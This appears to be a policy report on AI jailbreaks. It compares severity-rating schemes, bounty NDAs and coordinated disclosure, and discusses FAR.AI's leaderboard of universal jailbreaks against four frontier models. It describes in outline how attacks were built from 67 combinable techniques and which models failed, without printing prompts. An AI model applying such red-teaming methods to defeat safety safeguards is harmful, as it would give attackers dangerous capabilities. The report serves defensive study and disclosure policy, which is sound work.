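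Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak with some capability gain and reports it privately, so it scores 0 for discoverability. If the researcher then publishes the technique, its discoverability score rises to the maximum, while the other three scores can stay the same. Whether the jailbreak moves up a band depends on how close its total was to the next one. If it does, its official severity increases several times over, even though nobody has changed the model or its safeguards.

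This is partly right as a description of immediate risk. A jailbreak known to one honest researcher is less dangerous this week than the same jailbreak on a public forum, and a developer should consider this difference when deciding what to fix first.

But keeping a technique confidential doesn't stop other people from finding it themselves, and how soon they do depends on how hard it is to find. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If they had told only OpenAI, the draft's wording would allow a score of 0, even though a criminal group with similar skills might also need only six hours. The draft partly addresses this by giving very easy techniques the maximum score whether or not anyone has published them. It is less helpful for techniques that take a few hours or days to find, because a single score has to reflect both how hard the technique is to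 find and whether the person who found it has kept it confidential.

The rating also creates awkward incentives. A jailbreak is rated lower while the researcher keeps it private, which gives the developer a reason to prefer long confidentiality agreements. If the researcher eventually publishes because the developer did nothing, the developer can correctly say that publication made the jailbreak more severe. A researcher whose report is being ignored can also see that publishing would raise its priority. A bug bounty that paid by CJS level could pay less for a private report than for one about a technique already in circulation.

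The best fix would be to calculate two ratings, one for current conditions and one that assumes the technique is public. The developer would use the first to guide its immediate response. The second would show how severe the weakness could become, and it wouldn't change when somebody published the technique.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by AI companies. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November 2026 the Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework is meant to become a standard across companies. The Forum will take comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari's *Explained* reports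 that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

The framework rates a jailbreak's severity, meaning how serious it is, and its likelihood, meaning how easily someone could find and use it. It scores four components from 0 to 3, uses those scores to rate the two categories, and combines the results into a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's document "strikingly similar" to the Forum's but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's document.

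| Component | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's Version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 for nothing beyond existing tools, 4 for expert-level help with severe consequences | 0 for nothing beyond existing tools, 3 for abilities close to those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth, or capability scope | 0 for a single vulnerability, more for a technique that works on many targets or types of attack | 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated types of attack without a redesign |
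| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Low if the user needs great skill with language models, high if the model does most of the work | 0 if an expert has to steer the model, 3 if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0 for months of specialist work or a confidential report, full marks for a public or very easy technique | 0 if the search needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look the technique up |

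The change in the last row matters most for publication. Tom's Hardware describes the Forum's 0 as depending on the cost of the search and the access it requires, and doesn't mention whether the finder keeps the jailbreak private. If that is the whole rule, an easy jailbreak no longer scores 0 just because its finder told only the developer. Publication can still raise the score, because a technique that anyone can look up scores 3. The increase would be largest for jailbreaks that were hard to find, which are also the ones where publication helps attackers most.

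The Forum's framework also gives capability gain more weight than Anthropic's draft does. In the draft, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can still score points for being broad, easy and public. In the framework, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a small gain should keep the rating low. A popular jailbreak that saves a competent hacker ten minutes might therefore rate higher under Anthropic's draft.

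The top score for capability gain also means something different. Anthropic reserves it for help that would matter to experts, while the Forum bases its 3 on a comparison between the jailbroken model and a model with no safeguards. A jailbreak that removed every limit from a model only slightly better than free alternatives might receive a 3, although the attacker would gain little. The Forum could fix this before the final version by requiring a minimum gain over the alternatives for each score.

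The Forum is also less dismissive of jailbreaks that score zero for capability gain. Anthropic labels them informational, whereas the Forum, according to Tom's Hardware, stresses that they may still be harmful and that developers should handle them through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks, has a scoring system that involves much less judgement. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives the formula for its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) score:

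JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT (retargetability) is the share of tested subjects it works on, and FD (fidelity) is the average quality of the successful outputs. For bounty reports, 0DIN caps the counts at five vendors and ten models so that scores stay consistent as the list of products changes.

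0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%. These four measures contribute 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24 respectively, for a total of 0.695, or a score of 6.95 out of 10.

The formula has no term for what an attacker gains. A jailbreak that works on only one model but gets perfect answers on every subject scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65, slightly less than 0DIN's example. The score is the same whether the model is an old chatbot or the most capable hacking system on the market. Under these caps, a jailbreak of Mythos 5 alone could not score above 6.65, even if it gave criminals abilities that no other model offered.

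Unlike the other two scales, 0DIN's score accounts for how many models a jailbreak works on. If one technique works on the products of five companies, all five need to fix it, and far more users are exposed. Anthropic's breadth axis counts targets and types of attack, not the number of models that fail. 0DIN's formula is also easier to check, because three of its four terms are shares that anyone with the jailbreak and access to the models could remeasure. The score therefore suits a bounty programme that has to compare many reports quickly, but it is little help in judging whether a government should worry.

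### Lessons from CVSS

Both Anthropic and the Forum drew on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry has used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. It gave software companies, customers and regulators a common language. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, AI needs the same because developers will never eliminate jailbreaks entirely. If every model has some jailbreak, finding one means little unless we know how severe it is.

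However, CVSS is a poor guide to what an organisation should fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. A flaw with a high score may be on a machine that no attacker can reach, while criminals are exploiting one with a modest score. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency replaced its CVSS-driven deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that considers more context. A separate system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, the third version of this system lets organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs.

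The jailbreak scales improve on a pure severity score because half of their components measure how easily someone could find and use a technique. But none of the components covers whether anyone has used it. Several independent sources track real attacks on software flaws, while most of the evidence of jailbreaks being used on a closed model is in the developer's own logs. Anthropic already reviews Fable 5 traffic for signs of jailbreaks, so it could publish a rating with a statement on whether it had found the technique in use.

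The scales also rate the technique without considering where a customer runs the model. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, instead of by the technique alone. A developer can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the ratings themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores for their own systems.

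### Who gives the score

A company that rates its own failures has a reason to rate them low. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update the safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies before release, so a lone researcher probably has even less influence.

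A written rubric would help somewhat, because the tester and the developer could compare scores axis by axis. But capability gain, the most important axis, is also the hardest for an outsider to score. Measuring it properly requires knowing what the model can do without safeguards, and usually only the developer, its chosen partners and government testers have access to a version without them.

Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by the rated companies will lack credibility. It would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and the newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Moving the framework to OWASP would not by itself change who assigns the scores. Adding a second scorer would do more for credibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress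 Update* describes protocols for sharing information about jailbreaks, including the attack material itself, so one member could score another's jailbreak without anyone publishing it. AISI or CAISI would be a more independent choice of scorer.

### A baseline that other companies can move

Both scales measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond what is available elsewhere, so a rating can fall even if the safeguards haven't improved. Tom's Hardware notes that a 0 in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a 0 in 2028. If a developer reported ten high-severity jailbreaks one year and two the next, its safeguards might have improved, or its competitors might have released stronger models. Readers could tell which only if the developer listed the models and tools it used for comparison, or rescored the old jailbreaks against the new baseline.

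The more serious problem is that a company can use weak safeguards elsewhere to excuse its own. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with this adds little, partly because other models with fewer safeguards will do it. That is accurate for each jailbreak on its own, but if five companies' models all fail in the same way, each company can cite the other four and rate its own failure at zero, even though the five failures together have made the attack easier. A single capable open-weight model with no effective safeguards could lower the severity ratings for jailbreaks of every closed model. 0DIN's formula does the opposite in the five-company case, giving a technique that works on all five vendors the maximum score for the number of vendors affected.

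Scorers could reduce this problem by giving a second figure for capability gain, measured only against tools that aren't AI models. A large gap between the two figures would show that the industry as a whole had created the danger.

### Harms beyond hacking

Neither main scale covers chemical or biological weapons, where developers have built some of their strongest safeguards. Covering them would require changing the axes themselves, not just adding examples. Anthropic's cyber rubric gives its highest scores for help that matters to experts, while the tests of Constitutional Classifiers were designed around a novice who needs reliable help with a long process. A jailbreak that turned a novice into a competent chemist could be catastrophic even if it taught an expert nothing. The baseline would also be harder to establish, because testers can safely check whether a scanner finds Log4Shell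 but not whether public information is enough to make a weapon.

0DIN has gone further in coverage. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven scoring attributes for harms including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Each module scores from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content the model produced, so a high score may overstate the danger, as sometimes happened with Anthropic's bounty grader.

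### Scores that nobody has to publish

Anthropic proposed its scale mainly so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, which they can do in private. The draft doesn't require developers to publish scores or commit Anthropic to publishing its own. A private rating doesn't help customers or independent researchers, though it still helps a company decide what to fix first and might have slowed the rush to shut down Fable 5.

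If publication were voluntary, a company could also announce its CJS-0 findings and withhold its CJS-3s. Even a complete list would be hard to interpret unless readers knew how much testing the company had done, since a developer that barely looks for jailbreaks will have few to rate. A useful public entry would therefore give the four scores, the date, the models used for comparison, the scorer's name and whether an outsider had confirmed the fix, alongside a yearly total of testing hours. Publishing these details would not show an attacker how the jailbreak worked.

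Readers of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 can't tell whether the universal jailbreaks from AISI's last round of testing were as dangerous as those from the first. A severity rating for each jailbreak would have let them compare the two rounds without revealing the jailbreaks themselves.

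## Bug bounty secrecy and researchers who withhold their findings

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to attack their biological safeguards, but participants must first sign a non-disclosure agreement that restricts what they may reveal. A researcher who won't sign can post the jailbreak on social media, where criminals can see it as soon as the developer does. Researchers have few good options between silence and full publication, and almost none for some companies' models.

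### What bounty participants may say

OpenAI has run a series of private biology bounties since July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list and considered applications from researchers with relevant experience. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes and NDA but also required the winning prompt to avoid triggering moderation.

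The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), had five questions instead of ten and no set prize for using several prompts. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI called the GPT-5.5 bounty "public" in its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*. Anyone could read the invitation, but OpenAI chose the participants and the NDA covered their findings.

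None of these announcements gives the results of an earlier round. When OpenAI doubled the reward, it didn't mention whether anyone had won the previous prize, how many people had tried or how long they had spent. The increase could mean that nobody had succeeded, or that OpenAI wanted more people to take part. Because the questions and rules changed between rounds, a count of winners would not show a clear trend. It would still be more informative than the size of the prize, and would give an attacker almost no information.

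Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of its classifiers (Anthropic, 2025). Participants needed an invitation, which experienced red teamers could apply for. When that bounty ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of an ongoing programme as of March 2026. The programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose anything else, including jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit, with no time limit and no further obligation to them.

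Anthropic has published bounty results, including counts of partial successes, in both of its papers on Constitutional Classifiers. An NDA on participants therefore doesn't have to keep the results from the public, but it does leave the company as the only source. A participant who believed that Anthropic had wrongly rejected a report, or had announced a fix that didn't work, would need Anthropic's consent to publish the evidence.

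Anthropic's terms for cyber jailbreaks are much more open. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Gleave describe them in their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

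| Programme | Who can take part | Top reward | What a finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounties, July 2025 to April 2026 | Vetted invitees and accepted applicants | $25,000 | No prompts, answers, findings or communications |
| OpenAI's ongoing biology bounty, July 2026 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Subject to an NDA |
| Anthropic's Model Safety bounty, March 2026 | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they take part |
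| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme, 2026 | Anyone | None | The jailbreak, after coordinating the timing |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown led Anthropic to open the cyber programme, since biological jailbreaks are no less serious. The timing supports them, but there is also a safety reason to treat the two subjects differently. A successful biological jailbreak produces answers that could remain dangerous long after the developer fixes the weakness, and the same prompt may still work on another company's model. This justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, perhaps permanently, but not hiding that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer fixed it in April.

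### Why OpenAI's public bounties exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI has excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty since it opened the programme in April 2023. It said then that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI still gave this reason in the bounty's rules in November 2025.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a separate, public Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific risks, and again left jailbreaks out. The announcement doesn't directly explain the exclusion, but it allows rewards for some problems outside its listed categories if they create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying the programme rewards bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general product improvements. The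 earlier reason for excluding jailbreaks therefore probably still applies.

This description reasonably fits many jailbreaks, but OpenAI doesn't apply it consistently. The Safety Bug Bounty pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. These attacks also exploit how a model responds to text, and blocking one example may leave similar ones working. OpenAI's private bounties pay for jailbreaks too, so the company evidently thinks at least some of them suit a bounty.

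The number of trivial reports may be a better reason. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find, and OpenAI gives both as examples of jailbreaks it doesn't want in the programme. OpenAI could use a severity threshold to exclude these and still accept serious reports from people who haven't joined a private bounty.

OpenAI also pays much more for ordinary security flaws. In November 2026 it raised the maximum for an exceptional critical finding to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. The two maximums don't show what a typical finder earns, and a security flaw could expose many users' data. The jailbreak bounties of 2025 and early 2026 promised the full $25,000 only to the first winner. Anyone who found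 a second universal jailbreak could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, and was still bound by the NDA.

### Reporting a jailbreak without joining a bounty

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google argues that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on its in-product reporting tools.

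Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". It gave no acknowledgement and no way to track a report. The other was a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google might not act on it. Both tools were for reporting a particular answer from the model, so neither had a place to explain a technique that could produce hundreds of such answers.

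SpaceXAI asks people to report model problems by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak with screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and someone at the company may have read it and acted. But a researcher who hears nothing more can't tell whether a fix is coming, and has no basis for deciding how long to withhold the findings.

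The essay suggests that developers may ignore reports partly because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it explains any particular failure to respond. They acknowledge that an understaffed or disorganised safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

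The claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely goes slightly too far. OpenAI's November 2025 rules directed people with jailbreaks to a separate feedback form, and since May 2025 Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal biological jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums. Neither route is a good substitute for a proper programme, because OpenAI's rules set no deadline for answering a report sent through the form or fixing the problem, and Anthropic's offer concerns jailbreaks that are already public.

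Researchers also need legal protection, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its developer's usage policy. Security programmes address a similar problem with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not cover jailbreaks in programmes that exclude them.

OpenAI's rules were better in one respect, because they extended safe harbour to research on model issues, although jailbreaks earned no reward. To be protected, researchers had to follow the whole policy, which required them to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release. OpenAI aimed to give permission within 90 days but didn't promise to. The newer Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with several additions, according to SecurityWeek. A researcher whose report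 stalls may therefore have to choose between publishing and keeping the protection. A stronger safe harbour would still protect researchers who published a limited account after a fixed date.

### The jailbreak Pliny withheld

Some researchers keep a jailbreak secret even when no contract requires it. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who had claimed to bypass Fable 5 the month before, announced a universal jailbreak that supposedly worked on all leading models. Pliny cited the government's ban on Fable 5 and withheld the technique for a disclosure period.

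The claim is Pliny's own, and nobody can check it from the announcement alone. A universal jailbreak for one leading model would be unsurprising, given AISI's results. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. But Pliny's claim covers "all leading models", which is much stronger than a finding about two of four. Anthropic had also disputed Pliny's earlier claim about Fable 5.

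Withholding the technique was safer for users than posting it, but it also gave Pliny credit for a discovery before anyone else could test whether it was real. An independent tester could have checked the claim by running the jailbreak privately and publishing the date, the models and the number of requests that succeeded on each, without revealing the prompt. The results would also have helped show whether a disclosure period was needed and which companies had something to fix.

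### Reports that customers see first

0DIN gives its customers access to reports from its jailbreak bounty long before the public sees them. On 24 August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, so about 11% were public. 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days" of early access to the reports, which it says are the same ones vendors use to fix their systems.

A bank that runs a customer service chatbot could use a report to test its own system and add a filter before the model's developer finishes a fix. The finder's work also reaches more defenders than it would under an NDA with one developer, and at least some of it eventually becomes public. Most public entries on the page describe the kind of trick in a sentence or two, which is level 4 on the scale of detail.

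But 0DIN has a commercial reason to keep reports hidden, because its customers pay for information that other people don't have. The counts don't show how many of the 767 hidden reports concern weaknesses that developers have already fixed. If most of them do, the delay protects 0DIN's sales more than it protects users. Otherwise, 0DIN is selling information about working jailbreaks, and the risk of misuse depends heavily on how carefully it screens customers.

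Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If 50 customers can read a report and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before publication, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. 0DIN could reassure the public at little commercial cost by publishing how many hidden reports developers have fixed and the longest time any report has stayed hidden.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

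Coordinated disclosure was a compromise between security researchers who wanted to publish and companies that wanted them to keep quiet. It usually has five steps:

1. The researcher privately reports the flaw to the company responsible or to a coordinator.
2. The recipient confirms the flaw and works out which products it affects.
3. Everyone involved agrees to an embargo, a limited period in which they keep the details private.
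4. The affected companies prepare and release their fixes.
5. The companies or the coordinator publish an advisory, and the researcher publishes an account of the finding.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute. It has accepted reports and organised fixes across companies since 1988. CERT/CC also publishes advisories, so no single company can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

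Coordinated disclosure can still work when details leak early. In November 2026, details of Java4Shell, a serious flaw in the software that runs Java programs, leaked during an embargo. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Calif, the research firm that found the flaw, announced on 17 November that it would publish its findings early. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon. Calif then published its analysis but held back the attacks it had built for specific applications. Users who couldn't update immediately could disable the vulnerable code with a single setting.

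### Where the steps break for jailbreaks

The first difficulty is that one jailbreak may work on models from several companies. Oracle and OpenJDK could repair code that many Java users share, but each AI developer has its own model and classifiers and must build its own fix. Suppose a jailbreak affects five developers and each has an independent 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all five finish in time is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the finder will probably have to stay silent for longer or publish while at least one model is still exposed. If the jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, some copies will never be fixed, however long the finder waits.

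NDAs make this worse. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that bounty agreements don't clearly allow a participant to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also affects its model. The developer that received the report can pass it on, and Frontier Model Forum members have an agreement to share such information. But the finder can't make sure the developer does so, and companies outside the Forum may never learn about the jailbreak.

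There is also no agreed deadline for disclosure. Software researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months, whereas Anthropic's biology bounty requires confidentiality even after a fix. Anthropic is stricter with other organisations, which from January 2027 will have 30 days instead of 90 to deal with high-severity flaws that its Claude models find in their software, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. The policy doesn't apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

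Strictly applying the 90-day software disclosure deadline to biological jailbreaks would be dangerous. If a developer had no fix by then, publishing the prompt would put the public at risk to punish the company. The deadline could instead trigger a limited disclosure of the affected model, the type of harm, the date of the report and the fact that the weakness remained, while the prompt stayed secret for much longer. The developer would still have a reason to hurry, because customers and regulators would learn about the delay.

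The fix is the hardest step to adapt. A software company can usually correct the faulty code and give users a version number to check. A jailbreak fix may block the reported prompt but miss a reworded one, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6. Even a good fix may only reduce the bypass rate, so the parties would have to agree on an acceptable rate and a number of test attempts before calling the weakness fixed.

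Outsiders also find it hard to check a fix to a hosted model. AISI couldn't confirm OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5 even with the company's cooperation. Participants in Anthropic's bounty could retest an old jailbreak in minutes because they have free access to a version of the model and classifiers that reflects the live ones. But they would need permission to publish the result.

Jailbreak fixes can be easier to deploy than software fixes. A developer that hosts its own model can deploy a fix to all its users at once, while the Java4Shell fix required organisations to replace the Java runtime everywhere they used it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If so, companies have a weaker excuse for open-ended secrecy, at least for jailbreaks in those classes.

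### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's remedies

The essay proposes four measures that developers could adopt immediately and, later, an independent clearinghouse to receive reports and coordinate the response. The two sets of remedies address largely the same problems.

| Problem | What developers could do now | What a clearinghouse would do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have no reliable place to report | Accept reports all year on many kinds of harm, including biological and cyber misuse | Accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identity it has checked |
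| NDAs can silence finders permanently | Allow a general account after a fix or a set period, and allow reports to governments and other affected developers | Set a limited embargo, then help finders publish with credit |
| Developers grade reports by private rules | Publish the rules and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals | Grade all reports by one standard, with help from outside specialists |
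| A report may not reach every affected company | Regularly share jailbreak data and defences | Notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time |

The clearinghouse would also pay bounties from a fund supported by the developers and publish aggregate figures on how frequent and severe jailbreaks are in each model and how long they take to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Center for a New American Security, the Frontier Model Forum, Guidelight and SecureBio have made overlapping proposals.

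Narrower NDAs would be the easiest improvement. They would still protect full prompts and harmful answers, the parts an attacker could use, and a developer could adopt them without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic's cyber programme already goes further. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a personal interest in better treatment of researchers, since both find jailbreaks and have dealt with unresponsive developers. But they also know from experience where the present channels fail, and readers can check many of their claims about NDAs against the companies' published terms.

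According to the essay, Anthropic has argued that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may be tempted to sell jailbreaks on the black market. Others may publish out of frustration. The essay has little evidence that NDAs are driving skilled people away. It relies mainly on critical comments on the website Hacker News about the GPT-5.5 bounty, including one that said signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". OpenAI and Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing how many invited researchers decline to sign.

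A clearinghouse would be harder to build. It would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, making it an attractive target for thieves and foreign governments. It could reduce the danger by deleting harmful answers after grading them and by storing prompts separately from the names of the affected models, but it would still need strong security and stable funding.

Developers may also object to the plan to notify governments at the same time as companies. An embargo gives a company little protection if a government can act on the first report, as happened with Fable 5. The clearinghouse would need to agree with officials on how quickly it would grade a jailbreak and when a risk was serious enough for them to act before the grading was finished.

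A small part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Researchers can use it without joining a developer's bounty program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave caution that the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. CERT/CC can forward a jailbreak report to Google or SpaceXAI, but those companies would still have to confirm the weakness and fix it.

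## Public rankings that name the weakest models

A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately can't make the developer fix it. To put public pressure on developers, FAR.AI, the research organisation that Gleave leads, launched the AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. It ranks models from four companies by how hard it was to break their safeguards. FAR.AI named the two models that failed, whereas AISI had left names out of its main comparisons.

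Buyers and regulators had little other information to rely on. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

### 1,500 attacks on each model

*AI Security Leaderboard* describes how the team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks for the test, adapting most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums and developing a few itself. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack after each refusal because they would have cost too much to run at this scale.

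The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with no stated motive, and the other half stated a harmful aim. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI instead tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain if fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests with the same pass mark, and ran only those that passed again on the full set. This saves a lot of money and loses few good attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% has only about a 3% chance of failing the first round.

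A language model graded the answers on whether they complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the published counts are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, which means the counts don't measure how much an attacker would gain.

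### Two models with hundreds of jailbreaks and two with none

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding one, median of five domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
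| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The totals are 448 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the attacks share building blocks, so the totals overstate the number of separate weaknesses, and a larger test would have produced larger totals. The success shares are more informative because they show that someone who knows roughly what works hardly needs to search. About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%.

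Neither weak model was weak in every domain, since the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either. Google's system blocked at least 97% of the plain biology requests before Gemini could answer, but none of the plain requests on explosives or cyber. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave suggests that developers worked on biology first and that the other weapons never became a top priority. He adds that biology questions are also easier to divide into safe and dangerous ones. If he is right, these companies know how to build stronger safeguards but have not extended them to the other domains.

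FAR.AI also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. All four models refused every request that stated a harmful aim. But when jailbreaks were used, according to Gleave, the models answered openly malicious requests about as readily as neutral technical ones.

### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

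FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini.

This method fails when the search finds nothing, since it would mean dividing by zero. For those cases FAR.AI modelled an attacker who tests one candidate at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it if fewer than half succeed. Any survivor goes through a longer test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

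cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (V ÷ W) × R

where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that survive the first eight requests, V is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R raises the cost if the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer independent chances of finding one.

If no candidate works, W is zero and the cost is infinite, so FAR.AI sets W to about 3, following the rule of three. With 1,000 candidates, the attacker would try about 333 on average. FAR.AI puts the resulting minimum cost at $14,200.

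FAR.AI's claim of a gap of "over a hundredfold" therefore compares figures from two different methods. The $14,200 minimum is 245 times Grok's $58, but only 87 times the $164 that the second method gives for Grok's median domain. The real gap could be much larger, since $14,200 is a lower limit. The order of the models also stayed the same whichever assumptions FAR.AI changed. But FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain where it found no jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 on biology. That figure reflects the limit of the search, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

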